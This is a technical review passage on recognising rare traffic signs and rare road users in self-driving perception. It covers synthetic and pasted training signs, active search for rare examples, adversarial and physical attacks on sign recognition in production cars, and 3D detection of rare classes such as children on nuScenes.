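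Rotation and colour removal also affect some signs more than others. Rotating a turn arrow far enough makes it point straight ahead. Removing colour hardly matters for a stop sign, whose shape is unique, but it takes away one of the main differences between a red-ringed maximum speed limit sign and a blue minimum speed limit sign with the same number.

Researchers had already measured similar uneven effects on ordinary photographs. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, found that random cropping, a standard way to raise average accuracy, lowered a network's accuracy on the ImageNet class "barn spider" from 68 to 46 per cent. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, investigated the cause of such losses, which reach about 20 points on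 ImageNet, by checking the affected classes against better labels that allowed several correct answers per image. Most of these classes were ambiguous, often appeared together in photographs or differed only in fine details, and augmentation shifted the network's preference from one class to a closely related one. Part of the apparent loss came from reasonable answers that did not match the original labels. Choosing the augmentation separately for each class recovered some of the real loss.

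That explanation does not justify errors on traffic signs. Reading a speed limit of 90 as 80 is always wrong, whereas a blurred photograph of a spider may reasonably be given either of two similar labels.

### Synthetic signs in real photographs

Altering existing training images cannot help with a sign class that appears in none of them. Konushin, Faizov and Shakhuro (2021) addressed this case in *Road images augmentation with synthetic traffic signs using neural networks*. Their Russian dataset has 205 sign classes, of which 106 appear in the training set. The other 99 appear only in the test set and are the "rare" classes in their results. They account for 1,622 of the 25,613 test signs, or about 6 per cent.

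The researchers had a clean drawing of every sign, and they needed to make it look like part of a photograph. They compared three methods, of which the most elaborate, called Styled, has four steps:

1. A network erases a real sign from a photograph and fills the gap with plausible background.
2. Two small networks turn the drawing of the new sign and the surrounding background into a list of 612 numbers.
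3. A generator network draws a sign from those numbers, with lighting and blur to match the scene.
4. Software puts the result back where the real sign stood, at a realistic height and distance.

The generator trains alongside networks that learn to tell its output from real signs, and it improves until they can no longer do so reliably. An additional penalty keeps the generated sign close to the drawing. The two simpler methods, Pasted and Cycled, place the drawing on the background and retouch it. Cycled also trains by restoring real signs that the software has removed, so its output can be compared with the originals.

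The table gives the percentage of cropped signs that a standard classifier labelled correctly. CGI-GAN is an older synthetic dataset made from 3D models of signs on posts.

| Training data | Rare signs | Common signs | All signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 0.00 | 94.88 | 88.87 |
| Real and CGI-GAN | 53.82 | 95.39 | 92.75 |
| Real and Pasted | 68.74 | 93.22 | 91.67 |
| Real and Cycled | 68.19 | 93.64 | 92.03 |
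| Real and Styled | 69.67 | 94.39 | 92.82 |
| Styled only | 69.42 | 69.97 | 69.94 |

The zero in the first row is unavoidable because the classifier had no examples of the rare classes. Adding the Styled signs made it correct on about 1,130 more rare signs and about 118 fewer common ones. The overall gain depends on the proportion of rare signs in the test set. At these accuracies, the Styled signs would lower overall accuracy if rare signs made up less than about 0.7 per cent of the total. A car on ordinary roads may well encounter rare signs less often than that, so the case for the synthetic signs has to rest on the harm that misreading a rare sign can cause.

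In the last row, the classifier trained only on synthetic signs, with similar numbers of rare and common ones, and did almost equally well on both. The rare signs in this dataset are therefore not much harder to recognise, and the gap in the other rows comes mostly from the training data. Adding real photographs raised accuracy on common signs from 70 to 94 per cent but left rare signs at about 70. Photographs of common signs thus did little for rare ones, and a real photograph was evidently much more useful for training than a synthetic one. Image generators have improved a great deal since 2021, so that difference may well be smaller now.

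A second classifier did better. It first estimates whether a sign belongs to a rare or a common class, then labels common signs in the usual way and gives a rare sign the label of the most similar synthetic examples. With Styled data, it recognised 76.3 per cent of rare signs and 95.3 per cent of common ones. Its average recognition rate across the rare classes was lower, at 66.4 per cent, so it tended to do worst on the classes with the fewest test signs. It also gave rare labels to too many signs. Precision, the share of signs given a label that belong to that class, averaged 58.7 per cent over the rare classes and 93.5 per cent over the common ones. On the road, mistaking another sign for a rare one could be as harmful as missing a rare one.

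Konushin and colleagues also tested a detector, which has to find signs in the whole image. They scored it by area under the curve (AUC), which is higher when the detector finds more signs with fewer false alarms. A detector trained only on real photographs scored 85.9 on rare signs and 89.3 on common ones. Its training data included no rare signs, but they share shapes and colours with the signs it was trained on. After a classifier labelled the detections, the scores fell to 58.6 for rare signs and 86.6 for common ones, so identifying a rare sign was much harder than finding it.

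Adding styled signs to the detector's training data raised the combined score on rare signs to 64.2 but lowered the score on common signs slightly, to 86.1. The drop disappeared when the researchers left the real signs in place and added synthetic ones at new positions that a network rated as plausible, which gave scores of 65.0 and 86.7. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so the 0.1-point gain over the original score on common signs could easily be chance. Inserting drawings without any processing reduced the combined score to 34.0 on rare signs and 82.9 on common ones.

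### Pasting official drawings

Ge (2023), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation*, used a much simpler method on TT100K, a Chinese dataset of street photographs. The dataset contains 27,346 signs in 201 classes, but 85 per cent of the signs belong to the 45 classes with more than 100 examples. Another 84 classes have fewer than ten examples each.

Ge's software finds a labelled sign, pastes the official drawing of another sign over it, varies the brightness and changes the label. This is easier than pasting in objects with depth, such as vehicles, because signs are flat and usually round. The software uses triangular yield signs to replace only other yield signs, and it does not paste low speed limits onto the green boards used on motorways. It increased the number of examples of the 65 speed limit sign from 2 to 1,052, and of the 110 minimum speed sign from 21 to 1,183.

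The largest experiment covered 50 classes and reached an mAP of 87.8 per cent, compared with 85.2 per cent for a dataset without pasted signs that contained only the 45 largest classes. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Ge takes this as proof that the method works, but the two lists of classes differ, so the scores are not directly comparable. Ge also does not describe how the test images were chosen or whether they contain pasted signs. For the limit of 65, a test could include at most two real photographs. If the rest were pasted drawings, a high score would mainly show that the detector recognises pasted drawings.

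In a smaller experiment that kept most of the classes the same, Ge pasted in 317 extra examples of each of six signs. Five of these signs already had scores from an earlier run, and their average rose from 81.4 to 87.3 per cent. The published figures imply that the average for the 19 classes without extra examples fell from about 90.0 to 88.9 per cent. Ge had picked signs with poor scores. Poor scores tend to rise by chance in a second run and good ones tend to fall, so chance may explain part of both changes. The five signs were not especially rare, with 116 to 562 real examples each.

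Leaving rare classes out of some of Ge's early datasets also led to errors. The 45-class dataset omitted the speed limit of 90, which had only 56 examples, and in road tests the detector mistook that sign for another speed limit. In another version, signs for a minimum speed of 50 appeared in the images without labels. Midway through training, the detector found all four minimum-speed signs in one photograph, but by the end it found only two. Training counted each detection of an unlabelled sign as an error, so the detector learned to ignore a real sign.

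### Searching for real examples

If real photographs are worth more than synthetic ones, it makes sense to look for rare signs in recordings that nobody has labelled. Jaghouar and colleagues gave a network one example of each of the 25 rarest Mapillary signs, among 18,306 training images. A pool of 38,284 further signs contained between 4 and 50 more examples of each rare class, and the researchers treated this pool as unlabelled. They then repeated three steps:

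1. Train the network on the labelled images.
2. For each rare class, rank every image in the pool by the network's estimated probability that it belongs to the class.
3. Label the top 50 images for each class and move them to the training set.

The first round found an average of 22 new examples per rare class, compared with fewer than five when images were chosen at random or because the network was most uncertain about them. After three rounds, the F1 score on the rare classes had risen from 0.17 to 0.72. (F1 combines precision with the share of signs found, and 1 is perfect.) The gains then levelled off because hardly any rare signs remained in the pool.

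The method works even though the network almost never assigns a high probability to a rare sign. In one case, 16 of the 20 highest-ranked images showed the right sign, but the network gave none of them a probability as high as 0.1. Before softmax, the network's score for class $i$ is $W_i\cdot z + b_i$, where $z$ is the list of features the network extracts from the image, $W_i$ is the pattern of features typical of class $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant for the class. A network trained on one example of a sign and thousands of other images learns a very low $b_i$ for that sign, because nearly all the training images show something else.

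Lowering $b_i$ by 5 divides the odds of class $i$ by about 148 for every image in the pool. An image with odds of 10 to 1 in favour then has a probability of about 0.06, and one with odds of 10 to 1 against has a probability of about 0.0007. Neither receives the rare label, but the first still ranks far above the second. The low probabilities therefore come largely from the same frequency effect that balanced softmax corrects during training, and this effect does not change the ranking.

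Three rounds require people to label 3,750 images, about a tenth of the pool. The final score is less certain than the number of examples found, because the validation set had only two or three images of each rare class. The main results cover only the rare classes, so they do not directly measure how the method affects performance on common signs. Any harm is probably small, since every added image is a real photograph with a correct label.

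Embacher and colleagues had much less success searching for rare objects in whole road scenes than Jaghouar and colleagues had searching for rare signs. Jaghouar and colleagues' pool contained only signs that someone had already found and cut out, which removed most of the difficulty. They also point out that people design signs to be easy to tell apart, which isn't true of animals or unusual vehicles.

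For five of the signs, the researchers started the search from a synthetic drawing on Wikipedia instead of a single photograph, and the network found real examples about as quickly. A team could therefore use an official drawing to find real photographs and train on those, provided its vehicles had recorded the sign at least a few times. For a sign they had never recorded, the team would still need synthetic examples.

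### Signs under attack and in bad conditions

The studies of pasted signs and active search measured accuracy on unaltered test images, whereas Chen and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on GTSRB. Before training, they added rotated, shifted and distorted copies of the training images until every class had 10,000 images, 430,000 in all. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255.

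The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 98.57 to 21.05 per cent under attack. A network with adversarial training scored 97.59 per cent on unaltered images and 83.24 per cent under attack. Signs seem to be easier to protect than the small photographs in CIFAR-10, perhaps because their designs are distinct. Balancing the classes also removes the frequency term that pushes the boundary into the rare class during adversarial training. But 10,000 variants of a few hundred photographs are less diverse than 10,000 separate photographs, so the smaller classes may still have been weaker. The published accuracy covers all 43 classes together, so it doesn't show whether they were.

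An attacker on a real road would be more likely to use a sticker than to change every pixel slightly. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, simulated stickers on digital images of American stop signs. Standard adversarial training left accuracy below 50 per cent under the stronger sticker attacks, though this kind of training worked reasonably well against the small pixel changes it was designed for.

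One alternative is to train networks on images in which a rectangle covers about 5 per cent of the area. For each image, the software tries a grey rectangle in every position, keeps the position that raises the network's loss most, and fills the rectangle with the most harmful pattern it can find. Networks trained this way classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs correctly under the sticker attack, although no training image contained the stickers used in the test.

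The defence seems to have reduced accuracy on other signs. On unaltered images, the defended network still recognised every stop sign, but its accuracy on the full set of signs was about 95 per cent, compared with 98.69 per cent for the ordinary network. The stop-sign result rests on only 40 test images. Wu and colleagues had also kept just 16 of the 47 sign types in the dataset, partly to reduce its imbalance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the defence protects stop signs, but it did not test most of the rarer types.

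VISAT covers far more signs. Yu and colleagues tested two widely used networks, ResNet-152 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, on 30,283 images from all 401 classes. They applied 19 kinds of disturbance, each at five strengths, in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as compression. They also attacked each network directly and tried each attack on the other. The table gives the percentage of signs the networks misclassified.

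| Test images | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.50 | 6.99 |
| Blur | 8.50 | 7.58 |
| Digital faults | 13.81 | 12.65 |
| Weather | 30.13 | 23.63 |
| Noise | 36.26 | 13.65 |
| Attack designed for ResNet-152 | 99.96 | 8.26 |
| Attack designed for ViT-B/32 | 99.96 | 100.00 |

Simulated weather, probably the most relevant test for everyday driving, raised the error to three to four times its usual level. The choice of network mattered most for noise. The attacks were very strong and could change each pixel by up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is more than six times the limit in Chen and colleagues' test. An attack that defeats a network on practically every image cannot reveal a difference between its common and rare classes.

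Yu and colleagues also labelled each class of sign by colour, shape, symbol and text, and trained networks to predict these attributes. This could help with rare signs, because a network trained on hardly any examples of a particular warning sign may still recognise a red triangle, and a driving system could respond cautiously to that. However, the researchers found spurious correlations between the attributes, so the network partly relied on unrelated cues. A disturbance that changed a sign's colour might therefore also affect the network's prediction of its shape.

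None of these robustness figures shows how accuracy under attack varies with how common a sign is. Chen and colleagues' result and those in the VISAT table are averages over all classes, and Wu and colleagues' result is for stop signs. VISAT is large enough for a better test. Researchers could group its 401 classes by number of training images and report the error for each group. They would need milder attacks so that differences between the groups could appear.

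## Attacks on the sign recognition of production cars

Robust accuracy measures performance on single images, but a car's camera records a sign many times as the car approaches it. Other software combines the network's outputs from these images before the car responds. An attack can therefore make the network misclassify the sign in most images without changing what the car does.

### From missed images to a missed sign

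Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied attacks that make a detector miss a stop sign. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four common detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then used those rates to simulate a car with tracking, planning and braking software. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, ten times at each speed.

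The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2 per cent against its detector, but no attack made the simulated car cross the stop line. The car's tracker, which links detections from one image to the next, always registered the sign in time for the car to stop. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of images when it was between 15 and 20 metres away.

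The attack also accounts for only about five percentage points of the 71.2 per cent figure. That figure is an average over all nine bands, and beyond 20 metres that detector did not find even an unaltered sign. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66.4 per cent.

However, tracking is not a dependable defence. When the researchers designed attacks around the whole driving system, including its braking distance, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by about 70 percentage points.

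### Known attacks on four cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested previously published attacks on production cars. It covers four cars from a list of five models and gives their results under codes such as C1 and C2, so readers cannot match a result to a make. The tests used STOP signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, both common in the United States.

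Two of the 30 combinations of attack, car and sign succeeded, a rate of 6.67 per cent. Both involved the STOP sign and car C2. None of the attacks on the 25 mph sign succeeded.

The researchers ran each test three times, at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so a single failed combination is weak evidence. Twenty-eight failed combinations are much better evidence that these attacks do not generally work on production cars. However, a car at 5 miles per hour spends six times as long approaching a sign as a car at 30, which gives its camera more chances to detect a sign that an attack is meant to hide. Hiding attacks might therefore work better at normal speeds.

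One likely reason for the failures is that an attacker usually has no access to the network inside a production car, and an attack designed for one network often does not work on another. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older attack, meant to create false stop signs, on eight detectors in simulation. The attack succeeded in 98.6 per cent of images on the detector it was designed for, but in only 0.5 to 20.4 per cent on the other seven.

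### Spatial memorization

The NDSS study found another likely reason in the design of the cars, which its authors call spatial memorization. It works as follows:

1. The car detects a sign ahead.
2. It keeps that sign in memory as it drives on, even if the camera no longer detects it.
3. It drops the sign only after passing the sign's position.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every opportunity the car has to detect it, because a single detection is enough to store the sign. To create a false sign, it needs to succeed only once. Let $a_i$ be the probability that the attack fools the system at opportunity $i$, and suppose that there are $n$ opportunities with independent outcomes. Then

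$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i).$$

The table gives the results for ten opportunities.

| Success at each opportunity | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.9% | almost always |
| 99% | 90.4% | almost always |

Successive images of a sign are similar, so real outcomes are not independent. If an attack worked in either all ten images or none, with equal probability, it would hide the sign half the time. But distance can also make the contrast between hiding and creating signs sharper than in the table. An attack that always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half has an average success rate of 50 per cent, but it never hides a sign and always creates one.

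Spatial memorization can't fully explain the attacks' low success rate. Three of the four cars had it, including C2, the only car that any attack fooled. C1 didn't have it and still resisted every attack.

Ma and colleagues' own attack suggests that false signs are the more serious problem. They tested patterns that most people do not take for a sign, meant to make two production cars report a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. Over ten drives in each arrangement, the false sign appeared on the car's display 97 per cent of the time. After each drive, the researchers moved the car away from the site to clear its memory, so that a sign stored on one run would not count as a success on the next.

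In the same researchers' outdoor tests, a false stop sign fooled a detector in only 47.8 per cent of images at night. They argue that, with spatial memorization, this rate would still be enough for complete success against the car as a whole. The low rate in the NDSS study therefore does not reliably predict how production cars would respond to newer attacks.

A sign on the display does not prove that the car would have braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where their false stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs and three earlier attacks never stopped it. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which studies patterns carried by pedestrians, reports several cases in which the network often labelled the pedestrians as a stop sign but the vehicle did not stop. How long a false detection persists and how the car responds depend on the system.

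The two kinds of attack also endanger different people. A car that misses a stop sign endangers crossing traffic, whereas one that brakes for a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway may be hit from behind.

### Consequences for rare signs

Spatial memorization should help with some natural errors on rare signs. A network that recognises a rare sign in only 30 per cent of images has a 97 per cent chance of recognising it at least once in ten independent attempts. A low score on single images might then matter little on the road.

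Storing detected signs does not help if the network misses a sign in every image, as it may when that sign was missing from its training data. Memory can also preserve a wrong label. Suppose a network labels a rare speed limit correctly in nine images out of ten and otherwise mislabels it as a common one. Over ten independent images, it has a 65 per cent chance of making this mistake at least once. Whether the driver then sees the wrong limit depends on how the software resolves conflicting labels.

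One of the two cars that Ma and colleagues tested did not support stop signs, so there was no such function to attack. A carmaker that leaves out stop signs may well leave out many rare signs too.

The NDSS results do not show how production cars handle rare signs, with or without an attack, because both signs tested are common. Researchers could test this by driving the same cars past common and rare signs that the cars officially support, and recording how often and from what distance each sign appears on the display.

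A sign's rarity can also make an attack harder, at least at first. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to create their patterns. Without adjustments for unfamiliar signs, its false stop signs succeeded in 82.2 per cent of simulated images, but its false Chinese speed limits succeeded in only 14.6 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to a lack of Chinese signs in the generator's training data. One adjustment raised the success rate for speed limits to 82.5 per cent.

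### The signs and models that researchers attack

*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) surveyed 19 attacks. Fourteen used GTSRB or the small American sign dataset LISA. Three more used detectors trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs whose only traffic sign class is the stop sign. The survey found few tests from a moving vehicle and little work on defences.

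Many of these attacks target the same two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) tested whether the results depend on that choice. They trained three established sign networks and five general-purpose ones on both datasets, then attacked a stop sign and a 30 speed-limit sign in each. On digital images, the established networks were much easier to fool. Two of the general-purpose networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, largely resisted the attacks.

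In a physical test, the researchers pinned printed stop signs to a wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows the percentage of images in which the network chose the wrong label the attack was designed to produce. LISA-CNN is the small network trained on LISA, and GTSRB-CNN is the large one trained on GTSRB.

| Network | Training data | Subtle alteration | Obvious alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
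| Small | LISA | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Large | LISA | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| CNN-STN | LISA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small | GTSRB | 1.7 | 39.1 |
| Large | GTSRB | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0.0 | 100.0 |

LISA-CNN failed every time, but the same small network was much harder to fool after training on GTSRB. The training data seem to matter at least as much as the network's design, and the researchers suspect that LISA-CNN failed because the LISA dataset is small. GTSRB-CNN, the other standard target, did well in this test. The test included none of the general-purpose networks, so their advantage is established only for digital images.

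The researchers kept only the 16 most common American sign types, which excluded rare signs before the attack began. Wu and colleagues also kept only 16 American sign types in their sticker experiment. GTSRB includes its smaller classes, but an experiment that attacks only the stop sign and the 30 km/h limit does not test them.

Newer studies have varied the attacks and defences more than the signs they test. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) still used GTSRB-CNN in its physical tests, with signs printed on A4 paper. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested a light-based attack on a real stop sign and a real 30 km/h sign at up to 20 metres.

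*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a defence on a single 35 mph sign with printed patches. Four networks read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases with the defence, compared with 6 of 16 without it. The 16 cases came from only four photographs, each taken at a different distance, so they are not independent. The longest distance was 4.6 metres, which is much too short for a car travelling at 30 mph to stop.

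These experiments do not measure the class-wise robustness gap of production cars, because they do not compare how well a car resists attacks on common and rare signs. The road tests also used cars with human drivers, not an ADS. An ADS with a detailed map might already have the sign's position, which could limit the effect of hiding the sign.

### Redesigning the signs

Sign designs are a human choice, so it is possible to change the signs as well as the networks. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, extend the min-max problem of adversarial training to include the design $d$ of the signs:

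$$\min_{d,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(d)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $D(d)$ is the distribution of images that the design would produce. The outer minimum now covers both the network's parameters and the appearance of the signs. The signs' outlines stay fixed because drivers rely on them to tell warnings from prohibitions.

The researchers worked with seven signs, including "slippery road" and "no overtaking". For each sign, they collected five alternative pictograms (the symbols in the middle) and chose the one that gave the highest robust accuracy after adversarial training. They then adjusted the pictograms' colours in small steps while continuing to train the network, and found that colour contributed more to robust accuracy than shape did.

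| Attack | Accuracy under attack, original signs | Accuracy under attack, new signs | Ordinary accuracy, original signs | Ordinary accuracy, new signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | 49.25% | 74.43% | 87.84% | 93.47% |
| Patches over about 5% of the image | 67.53% | 83.86% | 95.81% | 97.11% |

Both networks in each comparison had adversarial training, so the gains of 25 and 16 points are in addition to those from the training. People could still read the new signs. In a study of 108 participants, who saw a key first, average accuracy was 94 per cent with the original designs, 90 per cent with those meant to resist pixel changes and 93 per cent with those meant to resist patches.

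All the images were synthetic, and the attacks were digital. The seven classes had equal numbers of images, so the experiment does not show whether a better design can make up for a shortage of examples. A better design might do so if a distinctive symbol takes fewer images to learn.

Colour may be less useful with a full set of signs. The process tended to produce colours near the seven non-white extremes of the colour range, and there were only seven signs. With the 43 classes in GTSRB, many signs would need similar colours. Each type of attack also led to a different design, so a road authority would have to choose which attack to guard against. Shua and colleagues say the method is not ready for use on roads and suggest that colour-blind readers need separate consideration.

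The main practical objection is the cost of replacing a country's signs and teaching drivers the new ones. The researchers acknowledge that economic and policy constraints may make other applications, such as number plates, more suitable. Replacement would also take years, during which cars would have to recognise both designs, and each new sign would begin as a rare class with hardly any real photographs. A country could replace its rarest signs first because there are fewest of them, but drivers would then have the least practice with the new designs.

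## Detecting rare objects and road users in three dimensions

To steer around a cyclist or an excavator, a car needs to know the object's position, size and direction, whereas it can obey a sign without knowing exactly where the sign stands. 3D detectors estimate these properties from lidar points, camera images or both. Engineers can work from official drawings of signs, but they have none for objects such as strollers, excavators and debris, which come in many shapes.

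### Scoring a 3D detector

For each object, a 3D detector outputs a box, a class, a confidence score and often a velocity. Seven numbers define the box: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading.

Average precision (AP) measures one class at a time. The scoring software ranks all predicted boxes with that class label by confidence and works down the list. A box is correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object of the same class that no higher-ranked box has matched. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

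Suppose a test set contains four strollers. When the detector's "stroller" boxes are ranked by confidence, the first and third are correct and the rest are wrong. Precision is 1/1 when the detector finds the first stroller and 2/3 when it finds the second. In its simplest form, AP averages these values over all four strollers, with zero for the two it missed, which gives 41.7 per cent.

The nuScenes benchmark repeats the calculation for four permitted distances $d$, in metres, and takes the mean:

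$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d\,\in\,\{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \mathrm{AP}_d.$$

The dataset's paper, *nuScenes* (2020), reports average precision for PointPillars, an early lidar detector, at match distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. For cars the scores were 53.0, 69.6, 74.1 and 76.9, which average 68.4. For construction vehicles they were 0.0, 1.2, 5.9 and 9.4, which average 4.1. Construction vehicles scored low even at the generous tolerance of four metres, so poorly placed boxes explain only part of the low average.

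A detector can find the objects and still have a low AP. If it finds a child but labels the box "adult", AP counts a missed child and a false detection of an adult, although the car might well brake in time.

### What the standard score merges and leaves out

Annotators sorted the objects in nuScenes into 23 classes, but the standard benchmark scores only ten. It merges similar classes and excludes those with fewer than 10,000 labelled boxes. It counts children, construction workers and police officers as pedestrians, along with other adults, and does not score strollers, wheelchairs, ambulances, police vehicles, animals or debris.

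*NuScenes Dataset*, a data card for the collection, lists 208,240 boxes for adults, 9,161 for construction workers, 2,066 for children and 727 for police officers. Children therefore make up 0.9 per cent of the pedestrian class. A detector that found every pedestrian except the children would lose about one point on that class and about 0.1 points on the mean over ten classes. Missing every police vehicle (638 boxes), wheelchair (503), stroller and ambulance would not lower its score.

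The benchmark also leaves out "pushable or pullable" objects, such as shopping carts and rubbish bins, although they have 24,605 boxes, more than the 10,000-box rule requires.

The merging affects training as well as scoring. The nuScenes code in MMDetection3D, a software toolbox for building detectors, converts the labels "child", "construction worker" and "police officer" to "pedestrian". A detector trained on the converted labels cannot report children separately from other pedestrians.

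Box counts also overstate how many different objects the data contain. Each nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and is labeled twice a second, so one object can account for about 40 boxes. The dataset's 49 ambulance boxes could come from only two ambulances. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) left emergency vehicles out of its tests on Lyft, a similar dataset, because the validation data contained only one such vehicle, repeated in nearly identical frames.

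Researchers who study rare objects use a longer list of 18 nuScenes classes, which includes children, strollers and debris. They group the classes as common, medium or rare and average the AP within each group. Even this list seems to put police vehicles and ambulances in one class, of which ambulances would make up only 7 per cent.

*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared several existing detectors on the 18 classes. CMT, which uses lidar and cameras, scored highest on common classes, at 79.9, but scored only 4.8 on rare ones. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, scored 76.4 on common classes and 3.5 on rare ones.

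### Repeating and pasting rare objects

An older remedy, class-balanced sampling, repeats recordings that contain rare classes so that those classes appear more often in training. But a recording with a stroller usually also contains cars and adults, so the sampling repeats those too.

Object pasting avoids this problem. Software stores the lidar points and bounding box of every labelled object, then inserts stored objects into other recordings where there is free space. GT-Aug uses this method, and *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known system that combines pasting with class-balanced sampling.

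Both remedies give a rare class more weight in the average loss, which counteracts the effect of class frequency on the decision boundary. However, they add little information about what the class looks like. If a database holds 20 scans of excavators and the software pastes each one 50 times, the network trains on 1,000 excavators that are all copies of the same 20 scans.

This matters more for lidar than it might for photographs. Lidar points become sparser with distance, so an excavator scanned at 10 metres looks very different at 40 metres. The side facing away from the sensor returns no points, so a pasted scan shows one machine from one side. Construction vehicles also vary a lot, and Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) report in *nuScenes Revisited* that they are the most irregularly sized objects in the dataset.

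Pasting also tends to ignore the surroundings, so the software can insert an excavator wherever there is free space, even where no excavator would be. Most pasting methods change only the lidar data, so a detector that also uses cameras would receive points for an object that is missing from the image.

### Knowledge from internet images

Photographs of strollers and ambulances are common on the internet, even though they are rare in driving data. FOMO-3D, from the self-driving company Waabi, uses two foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data for many uses. OWLv2 finds objects in an image from a text description, and its developers trained it on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. Metric3Dv2 estimates the distance of every pixel from a single image. The detector combines them with lidar as follows:

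1. CenterPoint proposes 3D boxes from the lidar points.
2. OWLv2 searches the camera images for prompts such as "a child" and "a stroller", and draws a flat box around each match.
3. Metric3Dv2 supplies the distance, which turns each flat box into a rough 3D position. A small network corrects this position using lidar and image features from the region of space that the flat box covers.
4. The software combines the lidar and camera proposals and removes duplicates.
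5. A refinement stage compares each proposal with the lidar data, OWLv2's image features and the other objects in the scene, then outputs the final box and class.

For nuScenes, Yang and colleagues discarded the camera branch's proposals for cars, trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles, because that branch worked best for small or rare objects.

The table gives the mean AP for each group of classes. MMLF is the best earlier method for rare classes, and DETR is an image detector trained only on driving images.

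| Detector | Common | Medium | Rare | All 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-only version of FOMO-3D | 76.3 | 45.1 | 10.6 | 42.3 |
| MMLF | 77.9 | 59.4 | 20.0 | 51.4 |
| FOMO-3D with DETR instead of OWLv2 | 80.1 | 55.6 | 12.2 | 47.9 |
| FOMO-3D without camera proposals | 80.1 | 59.0 | 24.7 | 53.4 |
| FOMO-3D | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 | 54.6 |

Adding cameras through DETR raised the score by almost four points on common classes but by less than two on rare ones. Replacing DETR with OWLv2 then added 15 points on rare classes and none on common ones. According to Fong and colleagues, DETR's training images came from nuImages, whose makers deliberately looked for rare classes such as bicycles. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from OWLv2's internet training data, although the two models also differ in design.

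How a detector uses the foundation models also matters. Yang and colleagues added OWLv2 and Metric3Dv2 to MMF, an older method that discards lidar detections with no camera detection nearby. With these additions, MMF scored only 13.4 on the rare classes. It can't recover an object that the lidar branch missed.

The next table gives AP for individual classes, with the number of boxes in the dataset.

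| Class | Labelled boxes | MMLF | FOMO-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Adult | 208,240 | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Truck | 88,519 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| Pushable or pullable object | 24,605 | 58.1 | 50.0 |
| Construction vehicle | 14,671 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| Motorcycle | 12,617 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| Bicycle | 11,859 | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| Child | 2,066 | 8.8 | 29.8 |
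| Stroller | 1,072 | 37.7 | 40.1 |

Classes with more boxes do not always have higher AP. Motorcycles have fewer boxes than construction vehicles but score more than twice as high, probably because motorcycles vary much less in size and shape. Children have about twice as many boxes as strollers but score ten points lower.

Children score low largely because detectors mistake them for other types of pedestrian. When Yang and colleagues tolerated such mistakes, the score for children rose from 29.8 to 59.2. These mistakes may matter little when a car has to brake, though they could lead it to predict that a child will behave like an adult. But 59.2 is still far below the 91.2 that adults scored on the same measure, so confusion between types of pedestrian is only part of the problem.

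Yang and colleagues also tested FOMO-3D on Waabi's own motorway recordings, at distances of up to 230 metres. AP for pedestrians, who are rare on motorways, rose from 58.4 with lidar alone to 68.7 with FOMO-3D, while AP for vehicles rose only from 86.7 to 87.2. The recordings are private, so this result is hard for other researchers to check.

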